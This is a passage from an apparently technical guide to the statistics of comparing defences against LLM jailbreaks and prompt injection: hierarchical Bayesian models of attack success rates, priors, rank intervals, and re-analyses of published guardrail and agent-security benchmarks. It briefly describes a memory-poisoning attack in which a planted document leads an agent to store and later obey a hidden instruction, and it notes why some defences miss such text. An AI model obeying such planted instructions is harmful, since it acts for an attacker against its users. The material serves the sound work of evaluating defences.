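3. Average the differences of every pair of settings, including each setting with itself. Add up the weights of the pairs whose average is above the range, inside it and below it.
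4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (Benavoli and colleagues use 150,000 draws), and count how often each of the three totals is the largest.

The Wilcoxon test comparing GuardReasoner with Llama Guard under the nine attacks on Llama-3-8B gave p = 0.008 before correction. Without an equivalence range, the Bayesian test gives a probability above 0.999 that GuardReasoner is better. With a range of 2 points, the probability falls to 0.93, because GuardReasoner's advantage was 2 points or less under three attacks and it did worse than Llama Guard under a fourth. For GuardReasoner and WildGuard, the Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.16, and the Bayesian test gives a probability above 0.99 that the two are equivalent within 2 points.

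The 0.93 is the probability that "better by more than 2 points" is the most likely of the three outcomes. The chance that GuardReasoner would beat Llama Guard by more than 2 points under one new attack is only about 0.53, because it did so under five of the nine attacks tested. Like a bootstrap, the test can only reuse observed differences. Since GuardReasoner never did more than one point worse than Llama Guard, the test gives zero probability to its doing so under a new attack. With nine attacks, six of which share their prompts, "above 0.99" is far too confident as a statement about attacks in general.

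The signed-rank test also wrongly treats differences measured on 100 prompts and on 1,000 prompts as equally reliable. To address this, Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, use a two-level model. The lower level describes the noisy measurements within each dataset, and the upper level describes how the true differences vary between datasets. The upper level uses a Student distribution, whose heavy tails allow for an occasional extreme dataset. For one pair of classifiers, the signed-rank test gave a probability of 0.91 that the first was practically better. The hierarchical model, which allows for the noise, gave a probability of 0.46 that the first was practically better and 0.51 that the two were practically equivalent.

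In simulations with 50 datasets and a typical true difference of half a point, the signed-rank test found a significant difference about 25% of the time. The hierarchical model never did, and it detected the equivalence in about 40% of simulations. However, it has lower power when the true difference is just outside the range counted as equivalent.

The upper level of this model suits defences well, but the lower level must use a distribution for counts of successes and failures instead of a normal distribution with correlated folds.

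### A hierarchical model for attack success rates

Let p be the probability that an attack succeeds in one test case. The model works with the log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), because these can take any value while p has to stay between 0 and 1. For defence d, target model m, attack a and prompt i,

logit(p) = μ + α_d + β_m + γ_a + u_i + δ_ds.

- μ is the overall level.
- α_d is the average effect of the defence, set to zero for no defence. A value of −1 divides the odds of success by 2.7.
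- β_m and γ_a allow for weaker target models and stronger attacks.
- u_i makes some prompts easier to exploit than others. It comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
- δ_ds is the interaction between defence and setting, where s stands for the combination of m and a. It allows a defence to work better in some settings than in others, and comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ.

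Each verdict is then a success with probability p. If certain attacks work unusually well on certain AI models even without a defence, the statistical model also needs an effect for each setting. If each prompt appears under several attacks, the statistical model should also include an interaction between defence and prompt, since a filter may recognise the same request under every attack.

The standard deviation τ matters most for comparing defences. If τ is zero, the defence changes the log-odds by the same amount everywhere, and the results from all settings can be pooled. If τ is very large, results from one setting barely help predict results in another. The model estimates τ from the data and usually pools the results to a degree between these extremes, which statisticians call partial pooling.

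Corani and colleagues give a formula for a simplified case with normal errors:

estimate for one setting = w × (its own result) + (1 − w) × (average over settings),

where w = τ²/(τ² + the squared standard error of the setting's result). A noisy result gets a small w and moves most of the way towards the average. In their simulations, this shrinkage roughly halved the mean squared error with 5 datasets and cut it by two-thirds with 50.

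Suppose the undefended ASR in a setting is known to be 20% and the defence lowers the log-odds by 1 on average. The expected ASR with the defence is then 8.4%. The table shows the model's most plausible value after different results in that setting.

| Attacks that succeeded | Measured ASR | Estimate if τ = 0.5 | Estimate if τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 100 | 4.0% | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| 40 of 1,000 | 4.0% | 4.3% | 4.1% |
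| 0 of 100 | 0% | 3.6% | 1.7% |
| 0 of 1,000 | 0% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

Measured rates of 0% need no special treatment. Their log-odds would be minus infinity, but the model never calculates them. It uses the probability of seeing no successes in 100 prompts, (1 − p)^100, which is high for any small p. Observing zero successes therefore lowers the estimated rate considerably without taking it to zero.

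The model can also predict the gain in a setting that nobody has tested:

1. Draw a value of α_d and a value of τ from the posterior.
2. Draw a new δ from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ.
3. Add both to the undefended log-odds, convert the result to an ASR, and subtract it from the undefended ASR.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.

Suppose the posterior for α_d has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and τ is 0.5. At an undefended ASR of 20%, the 95% interval for the gain in a typical setting runs from 8 to 14 points. For a new setting, it runs from −1 to 17 points, because the defence may be poorly suited to that setting. The probability of a gain above 2 points in that setting is about 0.95. Reporting only the first interval makes the defence look more dependable than it is.

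Software such as Stan, NumPyro or brms fits these models by simulation, running several chains that each sample plausible parameter values. If the chains have not settled on the same distribution, the results are unreliable. The usual check is a statistic called R-hat, which should be close to 1 for every parameter.

There are also non-Bayesian models with the same structure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, applies statistical models to AI benchmarks. According to NIST, well-specified mixed models give similar estimates to simpler methods and measure the uncertainty more efficiently. Mixed models make more assumptions, but the analyst can check some of them against the data.

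### How evaluators have used these models

The published uses compare AI models, not defences, but the same equations apply. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting hierarchical models to evaluation results. One of its examples has uneven numbers of test cases, like the guardrail table, where some attacks have ten times as many as others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The average over all questions is about 78% because most of them test reasoning, while the hierarchical estimate of overall performance was midway between the scores for the two domains.

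Another example covers four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for agents, with ten attempts per task. Most tasks were either always solved or never solved. A statistical model in which all tasks of one kind share a success rate fits such data poorly, so Luettgau and colleagues gave each task its own rate, drawn from a Beta distribution. This version predicted the data better. Repeated attacks on a defended agent may well produce the same pattern, with the attack nearly always succeeding on some tasks and never succeeding on many others.

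Their rule for equivalence is less suitable for safety claims. Under this rule, two systems count as equivalent if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed against one defence and 0 of 20 against another. With a uniform prior, the second interval runs from 0% to about 13% and contains the first, so the defences would count as equivalent, although the second could easily be ten times worse. Testing a defence on fewer prompts therefore makes it more likely to count as equivalent. Reporting the probability that the difference lies within a stated range avoids this problem, because that probability falls when data are scarce.

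In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) account for near-duplicate prompts by grouping prompts with similar meanings into clusters and giving every prompt in a cluster the same success rate. The number of clusters is uncertain, so the method estimates it too. They tested two small open models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, on four sets of attacks from the security scanner Garak, including one that hides instructions in text to be translated. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent cases by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

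On attacks that try to make the model output terminal control codes, the plain average was 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia. With clustering, the rates were 26% and 24%, so most of the gap came from a few large groups of similar prompts. On the hidden instructions, clustering moved each rate by only about 2 points.

The intervals often became narrower, although fewer independent cases should mean more uncertainty. For Mamba on the control-code attacks, the interval shrank from 22–40% to 24–28%. This happened because the model averages over the clusters in the benchmark and has no level describing how clusters vary. Its interval therefore covers only these kinds of attack, each repeated 25 times. A comparison of defences meant to generalise to new kinds of attack would need that extra level.

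The largest study is *Same Model, Different Weakness*, by Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026). They tested four models that accept images on 363 harmful scenarios, in English and Mexican Spanish, with and without an image. Nine native speakers of each language rated every reply in that language, which gave 52,272 ratings. Their logistic regression has effects for model, language and image, all the interactions between these, and separate effects for each scenario and each rater.

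The interactions mattered because the models' ranking depended on the language. Pixtral Large had a much higher ASR than Qwen Omni in English (46% to 55% against 31% to 32%), but Qwen Omni had the higher ASR in Spanish (35% to 36% against 31% to 33%). Each language had its own raters, so a lenient panel could have lowered every model's rate in one language, but it is unlikely to have reversed the order. A statistical model without the interaction would have given the same ranking for both languages. The ranking of defences may also change between target models, which is why δ_ds belongs in the equation.

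However, Ford and colleagues did not include an effect for the individual reply. Nine people rated each reply, and their ratings agree partly because they read the same text. The interval for how much more harmful GPT-5's replies were than Claude Sonnet 4.5's (an odds ratio of 1.20 to 1.40) is therefore probably too narrow. Someone comparing defences would make the same mistake by treating several judges' verdicts on one reply as independent.

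### Priors when attacks rarely succeed

Critics of Bayesian methods object that the prior is subjective. Luettgau and colleagues reply that the analyst at least states it openly, so others can challenge it. The choice of prior hardly affects the results when there are thousands of cases and moderate ASRs, but it can change them a great deal for strong defences tested on 100 prompts.

Suppose two defences each have no failures on 100 prompts. With uniform priors, the probability that their true failure rates are within 2 percentage points of each other is 0.87. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, favours rates near 0% and 100% and gives a probability of about 0.94.

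The problem is worse on the log-odds scale, where a harmless-looking prior can nearly rule out low rates. Ford and colleagues use a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, which is reasonable for models with ASRs of 11% to 41%. As a prior for the overall level, it gives only a 1% chance to an ASR below 1%, where the best defences should be. The next table shows the most plausible ASR under three such priors after no successful attacks in 100 cases.

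| Standard deviation of the prior | Most plausible ASR |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% |
| 2 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.2% |

Luettgau and colleagues recommend a prior predictive check, in which the analyst simulates results from the prior alone to see whether they look realistic. If hardly any simulated defence has an ASR below 1%, the analyst should centre the prior lower. After fitting the model, the analyst should repeat the analysis with two or three other defensible priors and report how the main probability changes. If it moves from 0.97 to 0.85, the conclusion still depends on the choice of prior.

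The priors for the spread between groups need the same check. In several of their examples, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that puts almost all its probability on spreads below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. They have thousands of questions, so their data easily outweigh this prior. But in the setting where 4 of 100 attacks succeeded and the expected rate was 8.4%, a spread of 0.1 would give an estimate of about 8%, so the test results would barely change the estimate.

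The shape of the distributions can affect the results as much as the prior. When Wainer compared the three best classifiers using a normal distribution, the probabilities that each pair was practically equivalent were 0.83, 0.74 and 0.64. When he used a Student distribution instead, all three probabilities rose to 1. He kept the more cautious figures.

### Choosing the range

An experimenter who sees the results first can choose a range that gives the answer they want. In the example of 4 and 9 successes, a range of ±1 point makes A look clearly better, while ±5 points makes equivalence the most probable conclusion. Experimenters should therefore state the range and the reason for it in the note they write before the runs. Corani and colleagues also suggest showing the results for several widths, so that readers can apply their own standard.

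Wainer chose his range from the data, independently of which classifier won. He trained and tested good classifiers on two halves of each dataset, found that their error rates typically differed by 1.12 percentage points, and treated any smaller difference as irrelevant. Halving that range lowered the probability that the two best classifiers were equivalent from 0.83 to 0.51.

An evaluator could derive a range from repeated runs of an undefended system in the same way, but this would be a poor standard for safety. Noise in the test affects how easily a difference can be detected, but is unrelated to how much harm the difference does. A difference of one percentage point in attack success rate amounts to 10,000 successful attacks per million attempts.

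A fixed range in percentage points also makes all strong defences equivalent by definition. Defences with ASRs of 0.1% and 1.9% are within 2 points of each other, although one lets through 19 times as many attacks as the other. For low rates, it is more sensible to set a range for the ratio, for example by treating two defences as equivalent if neither has more than 1.25 times the ASR of the other. Showing equivalence then takes far more prompts.

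### When there are too few settings

The prediction for a new setting depends on τ, which can be estimated precisely only with many settings. The table shows the 95% interval for τ, as a multiple of the standard deviation observed between the settings, for an experimenter who uses flat priors and has measured the effect in each setting almost perfectly.

| Settings | 95% interval for τ |
|---|---|
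| 3 | 0.6 to 45 times |
| 5 | 0.7 to 4.3 times |
| 9 | 0.7 to 2.2 times |
| 30 | 0.8 to 1.4 times |

With three target models, the data can hardly rule out large values of τ, so the prior determines the upper end of the posterior. Flat priors such as those of Corani and colleagues, who allow spreads up to 1,000 times the observed one, are suitable for dozens of datasets but not for three. A half-normal prior on τ with a scale of about 1 is more reasonable, since it still allows the effect of a defence to vary several-fold between settings.

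The analyst should refit the model with half and twice that scale. If the probability of a gain in a new setting changes much, the paper should limit its claim to the settings tested, where τ matters less. The analyst can also leave out one setting at a time, predict its result from the others, and count how often the 95% interval contains the actual result. With nine settings, two or three misses would suggest that the model is overconfident. Passing this check is weaker evidence if all nine settings use the same prompts or the same target model, because the omitted setting then resembles the others.

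## Deciding which places in a ranking can be told apart

A table sorted by attack success rate (ASR) gives every defence its own place, even when two rates differ by a single prompt. A rank interval is more accurate because it gives the range of places a defence could hold given the noise, such as 1st to 3rd out of four.

### Building a rank interval

A defence's true rank is the place it would have if everyone knew the true ASRs. Among M defences, with the best in first place, it runs from

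1 + (number of defences with a lower true ASR)

to

M − (number of defences with a higher true ASR).

Without ties, both formulas give the same number. If two defences tie for the lowest ASR, each has ranks 1 to 2. Since nobody knows the true ASRs, a rank interval counts only the defences that are significantly better or worse.

Suppose we test four defences on the same 200 prompts. Attacks succeed on 6 prompts against A (3%), 14 against B (7%), 20 against C (10%) and 34 against D (17%). The table shows McNemar's test for each pair, with Holm's correction for six tests.

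| Pair | Prompts that beat only the first | Prompts that beat only the second | p | Holm's threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, D | 2 | 30 | below 0.0001 | 0.0083 | yes |
| B, D | 6 | 26 | 0.0005 | 0.010 | yes |
| A, C | 3 | 17 | 0.003 | 0.0125 | yes |
| C, D | 10 | 24 | 0.024 | 0.0167 | no |
| A, B | 2 | 10 | 0.039 | 0.025 | no |
| B, C | 5 | 11 | 0.21 | 0.050 | no |

C and D are significantly worse than A, and no defence is significantly better than A, so A's interval is 1 to 2. The same count gives intervals of 1 to 3 for B, 2 to 4 for C and 3 to 4 for D. Either A or B could be the best defence, since both intervals include first place.

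These intervals are simultaneous, meaning that we can be at least 95% confident that all four contain the true ranks. Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet (2018) developed intervals of this kind for comparing hospitals in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions*. They use Tukey's test, which separates two of four institutions with equally precise results only if they differ by at least 2.57 standard errors, or a p-value of about 0.01. This threshold would separate the same three pairs here. But the test assumes independent estimates, and estimates for defences tested on the same prompts aren't independent. McNemar's test with Holm's correction avoids this assumption.

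In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) use a weaker guarantee for each setting. They correct only for the comparisons that involve a given defence, which here means three tests instead of six.

| Defence | Corrected for all pairs | Corrected for one defence at a time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| D | 3 to 4 | 4 |

Each interval in the last column contains its defence's true rank with at least 95% confidence, but the chance that all four are right may be lower than 95%. The intervals for A and B conflict, because A's contains only first place and B's also includes it. These narrower intervals suit a developer who named one defence before the test, but a reader who picks the winner from the table needs the simultaneous intervals.

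Bootstrap intervals for ranks fail when defences are tied. They are made by redrawing the prompts many times, ranking the defences in each draw and reporting the range of ranks. If A beats an equally good rival by luck, most of the redrawn samples will also put A first, although the correct interval includes both places. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations with ties, bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals based on Holm's correction.

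### Predicting the rank in a new setting

The second level of their method predicts where a defence will rank in a setting that nobody has tested. The experimenter first calculates its rank interval in each of N settings, then sorts the lower ends and the upper ends separately. For a chosen error rate α, the prediction runs from the lower end in position

⌊(N + 1)α/2⌋

to the upper end in position

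⌈(N + 1)(1 − α/2)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding down and rounding up. If the intervals for single settings have 95% confidence, the prediction contains the new true rank with a probability of at least 0.95 − α.

The method gives a useful answer only if α is at least 2/(N + 1). With nine settings, the guarantee therefore can't exceed 75%, and a 90% guarantee requires 39 settings. Neuhof and Benjamini set α to 0.5 in their examples, which gives a guarantee of only 45%.

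The guardrail results on Llama-3-8B are too weak to meet even that low standard. GuardReasoner, applied to inputs, had the best average rank of the five guardrails compared earlier. But Fisher's exact test can't distinguish it from any of the other four under AutoDAN, DrAttack, MultiJail or X-Teaming, so its rank interval under each of these attacks is 1 to 5. With α at 0.5, the predicted interval for a new attack is also 1 to 5, which includes every possible rank. The guarantee also assumes that the nine attacks are independent draws from one population, which they aren't.

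A rank's prediction interval can be wide because of noise within each setting or because the rank really changes between settings. In a comparison of 44 prediction models on 51 datasets, two of the best models had identical overall intervals, but one had wide intervals on most datasets, while the other had narrow intervals on some and wide ones on others. More test cases would reduce the noise within settings but not the real variation between them. A paper should therefore report the interval for each setting as well as the overall one.

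### Why overlapping intervals prove little

Many papers instead print a confidence interval for each defence's ASR and leave readers to look for overlaps. Suppose two ASRs have the same standard error s. Their 95% intervals stop overlapping when the gap exceeds 2 × 1.96s, or 3.92s. But the standard error of the difference is

s√(2(1 − r)),

where r is the correlation between the two estimates. If the defences face separate prompts, r is 0 and any gap above 2.77s is significant. If they face the same prompts and r is 0.5, any gap above 1.96s is significant, which is half the gap at which the intervals separate.

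Requiring the intervals to separate is therefore equivalent to an unpaired test at p = 0.006. That is about as strict as a Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons, and it loses the benefit of pairing. Separate intervals are good evidence of a difference, but if they overlap, a test of the paired difference is needed to tell whether there is one.

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, report such intervals for five defences that decide which tool calls an agent may make. They measured leakage, the share of unnecessary tool calls that a defence would allow, weighted by potential harm. They could not use ASR to rank the defences because AgentDojo's standard attack failed even against their undefended agent. They computed the intervals by resampling AgentDojo's 97 tasks. Each defence uses a language model to write its rules or judge each call, and they tested four of the five with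 both Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Every pair of the resulting eight intervals overlapped.

| Defence, with Sonnet 5 | Leakage (95% interval) | Leakage in three identical runs |
|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% (6.2 to 10.4) | 8.1%, 6.2%, 7.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% (4.8 to 13.8) | 9.0%, 8.3%, 7.6% |
| Progent | 10.3% (6.9 to 14.0) | 10.3%, 10.4%, 10.5% |
| AC4A | 11.1% (7.1 to 15.6) | 11.1%, 13.6%, 9.6% |

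Across the eight combinations, leakage was lowest for Permission Assistant with Sonnet 5 and highest for Progent with Haiku 4.5, at 13.1% (9.1 to 17.1). Their intervals overlap, but the interval widths imply a p-value for the difference of about 0.03 if the two estimates are independent, or about 0.005 if their correlation is 0.5. A p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence here because this is the most extreme of 28 pairs, and neither value meets the Bonferroni requirement that p be below 0.002.

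With Sonnet 5 alone, the largest gap is 3.0 points, with a p-value of about 0.2, so each of the four defences has a rank interval of 1 to 4. Paired differences might separate some of them, but Sharma and colleagues did not publish any. The intervals don't include the variation between repeated runs. AC4A was last in the first run, but its third run was better than any of Progent's.

The fifth defence, Claude Code's Auto mode, is easier to rank because its leakage was clearly the highest, at 30.1% (26.1 to 34.4). However, the researchers could score it on only part of the test set.

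### What correction does to a published ranking

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven open models on the same 250 jailbreak prompts. They found that 14 of the 21 pairs of models differed at p < 0.05. They did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they used the Mann-Whitney test, which is meant for independent samples, even though every model received the same prompts.

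The published rates are enough to repeat this analysis with a correction for multiple comparisons. A test on the totals also finds 14 significant differences, and nine remain significant after Holm's correction. The tenth narrowly misses the threshold, with a p-value of 0.0046 against 0.0042.

The paper doesn't include results for each prompt, so a paired test isn't possible. But the prompts fall into five families of 50, and the average attack success rate runs from 7.7% for direct requests to 62.3% for disguised ones. Comparing the models within each family and then combining the results removes the variation between families. After Holm's correction, 13 differences remain significant.

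| Model | ASR | Rank interval from totals | Rank interval from families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 17.2% | 1 to 4 | 1 to 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4% | 1 to 5 | 1 to 4 |
| Phi-4-14B | 20.0% | 1 to 6 | 1 to 4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 26.0% | 1 to 6 | 2 to 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2% | 2 to 6 | 4 to 6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.8% | 3 to 6 | 4 to 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.0% | 7 | 7 |

Only Mistral's place is certain. The better analysis roughly divides the others into two groups, with Gemma possibly in either.

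These intervals don't account for errors in the judge's verdicts. The judge, Phi-4, also graded its own replies. The researchers had not yet validated it against human labels, and in a preliminary check a non-expert labeller found much lower rates of harm than Phi-4 did. A simpler judge that looked for refusal phrases gave Llama-3.1-8B the highest ASR, 40.8%, partly because it missed refusals written with curly apostrophes.

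How unclear replies are scored can matter just as much. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tried six ways of handling replies that were neither clearly harmful nor clearly safe, such as counting them as safe, counting them as harmful or dropping them. On HarmBench, where 55% of verdicts were unclear, a model's best and worst ranks under the six methods differed by an average of 7.4 places among 16 small models. On Simple Safety Tests, where 6% were unclear, the average difference was less than one place. A rank interval calculated with a single scoring rule does not include this uncertainty.

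### Whether benchmarks agree on the order

Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree. Suppose m benchmarks each rank n models. Add up each model's ranks, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every model has the same total. It is a rescaled version of the Friedman statistic, since χ² = m(n − 1)W.

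Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal rules to meet a target. For the eleven models with complete results, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), and they found no evidence that the benchmarks' rankings agree.

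A W of 0.10 is actually lower than chance would produce on average. W is linked to the average Spearman correlation between pairs of rankings (the ordinary correlation, calculated from ranks) by

average correlation = (mW − 1)/(m − 1).

If the rankings are unrelated, the expected average correlation is zero, so the expected W is 1/m, or 0.25 with four benchmarks. With eleven models, W must be at least 18.3/40 = 0.46 to be significant, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.28. If the true average correlation were 0.28, a study of this size would have only about an even chance of detecting it. The result therefore rules out strong overall agreement but not modest agreement.

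Also, one of the four benchmarks, InjecAgent, hardly ranks the models, because ten of the eleven had an ASR of zero and one attack in 50 succeeded against the other. Recalculating W from the published scores gives about 0.15, or 0.19 with a correction for ties. Both values are higher than the published one but still below 0.25.

AgentHarm also had only 50 cases per model. Ten of the eleven models failed on 4% to 20% of them, and even the lowest and highest of these ten rates differ only at p = 0.03 before correcting for the many possible pairs. Most of the order among these ten models could be noise, and noise makes benchmarks appear to agree less than they do.

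Some disagreements between benchmarks are much too large to be noise. On AgentHarm, Grok 4.20 failed in 74% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 4%. But on AgentDojo, with 250 cases per model, attacks succeeded against Grok 40% of the time and against GPT-5.4 every time. Results also conflict between the two prompt-injection benchmarks, as the three models with an ASR of 100% on AgentDojo all had 0% on InjecAgent. The order of the models therefore depends on the particular attacks as well as on the risk a benchmark covers.

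Model rankings agreed much more closely within AgentDojo, where Kendall's tau between pairs of task groups (banking, Slack, travel and workspace) ranged from 0.76 to 0.92.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026), a validity audit, shows that correlations between safety scores are unreliable with few models. It compared scores on AgentHarm with scores on R-Judge, which tests whether a model recognises safe behaviour in records of other agents. The correlation was +0.02 with 18 models but −0.64 with seven, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. The seven-model result was weak evidence anyway, because two unrelated rankings of seven models produce a correlation at least that strong about 14% of the time.

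Even 18 models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. Leaving out all the models from one developer could move it to anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39. But a shortage of test cases probably doesn't explain the disagreement in this study. When the researchers resampled the cases within each benchmark, the new rankings had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the original ones.

The audit also found that some benchmarks agree. Scores on AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test had a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models after adjustment for general knowledge (interval 0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this is good evidence that they capture the same behaviour, but not that either measures safety in general.

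### One ranking or one for each setting

These studies, except *Ajar*, rank models, and their results don't carry over directly to defences. When every defence protects the same target model, that model's weaknesses affect them all. This removes one source of disagreement between settings, but a defence can still work better against some attacks or on some models than others.

For a rough estimate of agreement, the nine attacks on Llama-3-8B can be treated as nine rankings of the five guardrails. This gives Kendall's W = 13.2/(9 × 4) = 0.37 (p = 0.01), compared with an expected 0.11 for unrelated rankings. The average correlation between two attacks is about 0.29. The attacks agree more than chance would explain, but far too little for one to stand in for the rest. Because six of them share their prompts, independent attacks might agree even less.

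A defence's rank may also depend on the target model. Niloy and Rahaman tried four defences on 20 prompts with each of two models. Paraphrasing the user's request cut the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B from 45% to 5%, which tied for the best result, but raised that of Mistral-7B from 50% to 60%, the worst result. An unpaired test of the difference between these two effects gives a p-value of about 0.01. However, this comparison was picked after the results were known, and the researchers used the judge that missed some refusals. The result is a reason to test more models, but it doesn't establish that the ranking reverses between these two.

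Pooling the settings into one ranking makes sense when they test the same kind of risk and no pair of defences clearly changes order from one setting to another. AgentDojo's four types of task would be good candidates for pooling. Pooling gives narrower rank intervals, because each comparison uses more data. The experimenter should still resample or compare whole tasks, and state how much weight each setting gets.

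A single place in a ranking can hide a reversal, where one defence beats another in some settings and loses to it in others. SmoothLLM, for example, did better than no guardrail under GCG but far worse under ActorAttack. To check for reversals, the experimenter can test each pair of defences in both directions in every setting, correcting for the total number of tests. A reversal is established if each defence is significantly better than the other in at least one setting. A setting with no significant difference is not evidence of disagreement.

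When a defence's rank changes between settings in this way, or when the settings cover different risks, such as jailbreaks and prompt injection, a paper should report a separate rank interval for each setting or group of settings with similar rankings. An overall score is then useful only to readers who accept its weights, so the paper should also show how the order changes under other reasonable weights.

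If attackers can choose the setting, the relevant figure is each defence's highest attack success rate. By that measure, SmoothLLM moves from last place among the five guardrails to first, because its highest rate is 89% and the others' are 91% to 96%. None of these differences is significant after correction, so all five guardrails have a rank interval of 1 to 5.

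## Estimating how many published gains would survive

Few papers on defences publish the case-by-case outcomes or repeated runs needed for a good test, so any estimate of how many gains are real must rely on the few that do. The estimate also depends on the type of gain. Gains over an undefended model can be large, because such models are often easy to attack. Differences between two competing defences are usually smaller, and when both attack success rates (ASRs) are near 0%, there is little difference to detect. In this section, a gain "survives" if it is still significant at the 5% level after correcting for the other comparisons in the same table.

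### Small effects on Agent Security Bench

The paper that introduced Agent Security Bench reported 39 effects, covering three prompt-level defences on each of thirteen models. Each was a single value with no repeated runs, seeds or variance. Bounite and Iklassov calculated that the median absolute effect was 2.75 percentage points. In their own runs, changing only the hash seed moved an agent's attack success rate by up to 5.0 points, and 32 of the 39 effects were no larger than that. They tested different models, though, so the comparison doesn't show that any particular effect was noise.

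Ordinary sampling error supports the same conclusion. If each rate came from 400 cases, as in the version Bounite and Iklassov used, a five-point difference would be significant in an unpaired test only if the two rates averaged below about 15% or above 85%. Between those limits, at most 7 of the 39 effects (18%) could be significant, even without a correction for multiple comparisons.

Some of the other gains might be significant under a paired test. The median effect corresponds to 11 cases out of 400, and a net change of 11 would be significant under McNemar's test if at most 25 outcomes changed in total. That is plausible for a stable agent, but a new seed changes about 57 outcomes on Llama-3.1-8B and about 38 on Qwen3-32B, even without a defence.

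Bounite and Iklassov then measured 18 new effects by testing the same three defences on six agents. Only five passed their worst-case margin test, and one of those was an increase in ASR, leaving four confirmed gains. The margins ranged from 3.2 to 25.8 points, depending mostly on how much the seed affected the agent. Six more effects fell short of the margin but would have kept their direction under any case-by-case mixture of the two measured seeds, so the number of real effects is probably higher than five.

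### Why one study finds 90% and another 9%

Two other studies from 2026 tested many comparisons and corrected for their number, with very different results.

| Study | Comparisons that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench, margin test | 5 of 18 | 28% |
| SkillShield, running harmful code | 54 of 60 | 90% |
| SkillShield, writing malware | 31 of 60 | 52% |
| Memory attacks | 10 of 108 | 9% |

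SkillShield is a set of security instructions that a coding agent's operator puts in the system prompt. In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of writing these instructions against five existing defences on six models, giving 60 comparisons for each kind of harm. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, with 27 categories of harmful code or eight families of malware as the units.

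The choice of comparison explains much of the 90%. The 60 comparisons use the narrowest version of SkillShield, whose instructions cover a single class of attack and which was tested only on that class. An operator would have to know the class in advance, and Wu and colleagues call this version an upper-bound reference. It cut the average ASR for harmful code to 14.5% or 10.1%, depending on how the instructions were written. The default version, which covers all classes, cut it to 43.6%, and the best existing defence, the filter Llama Guard 3, cut it to 42.7%. Wu and colleagues call these two comparable.

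The share is lower for malware because there are only eight families, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2⁸, or 0.0078, just below the threshold of 0.01 that Wu and colleagues used. A single tie makes significance impossible, and ties are common because strong defences often score zero on the same family. In 11 comparisons, SkillShield did better on every family that wasn't tied, but the difference was still not significant. The result also depends on the correction for multiple comparisons, which covers the five rivals faced by one version on one model. If it had covered all 60 comparisons, the first threshold would have been 0.0008 and none of the 31 could have passed.

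*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026), which tested attacks on an agent's long-term memory, had the lowest share. Leong put a malicious document where the agent would retrieve it, then checked whether the agent saved its instruction and obeyed it in a later session. The study tested six defences against this attack on nine open models, with 40 runs per condition.

Hardly any of the 108 comparisons showed a gain, so the fact that only 10 were significant does not mean that nine gains in ten were noise. Leong had registered 115 comparisons before collecting data, and 45 of them tested whether a defence stopped the agent from doing its ordinary task. No defence did so in the runs without an attack. Another 54 compared a defence's ASR with that of the undefended agent, and the defence lowered the ASR in only nine of these. All nine reductions were significant and at least 97.5 points.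 The tenth significant result was a difference between two models.

Most of the defences failed because they didn't detect the malicious text. Two of them inspect only the user's request, while the malicious text arrives in a retrieved document. Two others inspect the document, but their small classifiers didn't recognise it as an attack. The defence that worked, Memory Sandbox, removes the tool that the agent uses to read its memory. The low share is therefore due more to the limitations of these defences than to statistical noise. However, the study could easily have missed moderate gains. With 40 runs per condition, the test would detect a difference between rates of 0% and 10% only 21% of the time. According to Leong, 80% power requires about 80 runs.

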